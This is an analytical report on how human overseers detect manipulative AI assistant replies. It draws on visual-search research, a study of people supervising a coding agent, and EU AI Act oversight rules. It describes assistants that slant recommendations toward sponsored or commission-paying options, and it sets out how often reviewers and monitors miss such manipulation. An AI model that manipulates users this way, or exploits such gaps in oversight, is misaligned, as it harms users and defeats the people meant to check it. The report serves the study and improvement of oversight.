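Professional monitors would know what they were looking for, but unlike the judges in most experiments, they might read hundreds of honest conversations for every manipulative one. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In these experiments, people look for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, a tumour in a scan or a T among many Ls. Making targets rarer, while changing nothing else, has raised the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

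*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half of the images contained a target with one in which far fewer did, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, and their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no clear effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell images with a target from images without one. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true average shift is smaller. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices.

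The effect may be greatest for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-security game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A stricter criterion can be justified, because it also reduces false alarms. In the hotel experiment, about a third of the turns that the two researchers read were scripted manipulations. They caught 88% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. If only 1% of the turns had been manipulative, signal detection theory implies that the researchers would have been right most often with a criterion that caught only about 57% of the manipulative turns and flagged 0.1% of the honest ones. About 83% of their flags would then have been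 right. By the same rule, someone with a d′ of 0.2, which is typical of lie detection, should never flag anything.

It is unclear how strongly this applies to reading conversations. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, feedback that monitors of advice would seldom get. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they instead stretched a category to include milder cases as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees manipulation might therefore miss real cases or start to see it in ordinary politeness.

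Employers could mix known cases into the work and tell reviewers how they did on them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this reduced misses in a letter search. When people searched for two rare targets, the benefit for each depended on how often that target had appeared among the known cases. Reviewers who practise on flattery might therefore get no better at spotting a missing fact. Exaggerating people's failures is less promising. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, found that false feedback about missed cancers reduced misses but increased false alarms.

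Overseers can also miss problems that aren't rare. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. Each completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it contained an error that an automatic check caught; and in two, it contained an error that the check did not catch. Participants knew that passing the check did not guarantee correct code, yet they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that the check did not catch (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

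Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents did not help. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, the result suggests that people's alertness after a visible failure can fade quickly.

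The researchers had planted these errors in code that participants could run and test. Someone overseeing slanted hotel advice has no such test to prompt a closer look.

### What European law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will nevertheless give human overseers an important job. It requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to:

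- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An ordinary assistant that recommends hotels would probably not count as high-risk.

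Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to make good oversight possible, but not to show that overseers catch mistakes. Awareness of automation bias may do little by itself, since many bookshop users chose sponsored books even after a clear warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a reviewer who understands automation bias could still approve everything if they have only 30 seconds per case.

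For some systems that identify people from a distance, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. If each misses 40% of the errors independently, both will miss 16% of them, but that share could rise to 40% if they find the same errors difficult.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some manipulation since 2 February 2025 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* notes. A slightly overpriced hotel room probably wouldn't qualify, but a ruined pension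 might. Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the manipulation, and victims who haven't noticed it won't complain.

### Four jobs for a person

People could report manipulation when they notice it, answer surveys that a company pools, audit an assistant after learning what to look for, or review replies that an automatic system has flagged. All of these jobs except answering surveys involve judging single replies. To compare those three, suppose an assistant sends a million replies, of which 10,000 are manipulative. The table uses rates from the bookshop, from research on lies, and from the warning program and the two researchers in the hotel experiment.

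| Who decides | Manipulative replies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, when asked about bias | 2,200 | 116,000 | 1.9% |
| Warning program alone | 8,700 | 228,000 | 3.7% |
| Program, then a reviewer with ordinary lie-detection skill | 4,100 | 89,000 | 4.4% |
| Program, then a reviewer as good as the two researchers | 7,700 | 4,600 | 63% |
| Auditors as good as the two researchers, reading everything | 8,800 | 20,000 | 31% |

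These figures are only a rough guide, because the experiments used different tasks and the bookshop rates describe whole conversations. They still show that the reviewer's skill matters a great deal. A reviewer with ordinary lie-detection skill would discard more than half of the program's correct flags, and the remaining flags would be barely more accurate. A reviewer as good as the researchers would keep most of the correct flags and remove nearly all of the false ones. But at five minutes each, checking the program's roughly 236,000 flags would take almost 20,000 hours, so the program would need a much lower false-alarm rate for this review to be practical.

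The 63% figure also depends on the reviewer and the program making unrelated mistakes. An honest reply that looks manipulative to a program may also look manipulative to a person. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, for example when people accept an AI system's wrong answer without question. It predicts that AI checkers will add safety because they don't get tired or distracted when people do. Reviewers could preserve that advantage by judging each reply before seeing the program's verdict.

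Auditors can choose the topic, ask about two hotels and compare the answers, so they don't have to read everything. If an assistant slants every hotel recommendation, an auditor as good as the two researchers would find out in only a few conversations, whereas a survey of ordinary users might need thousands of people.

Precise definitions make this work more reliable. Salvi and colleagues wrote a guide to 11 sales tactics, and two people used it to label 75 book descriptions. Their agreement reached an average kappa of 0.87, compared with 0.35 to 0.49 for the subtler chatbot in the DISARM experiment. Three AI models, whose findings counted only if all three agreed, found about 92% of the tactics the two people had agreed on, and about 91% of the models' findings matched those tactics. Both the people and the models had more trouble with the tactic of making a rival book sound dull, which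 was one of those most closely associated with readers' choices.

But these labellers were researchers with a guide and a catalogue, and we don't know whether ordinary people could do as well after an hour's training. People in the hotel experiment flagged few manipulative turns even after a briefing, although they were busy with other tasks and had not been hired as auditors.

Salvi and colleagues point out that it is difficult to check a system without access to its objectives and logs, and auditors outside the company also face this difficulty. They can pose as customers, like the actors who visited financial advisers, and see whether the assistant keeps recommending the same hotel to people with different needs. They would need the company's records to find out whether that hotel pays a commission.
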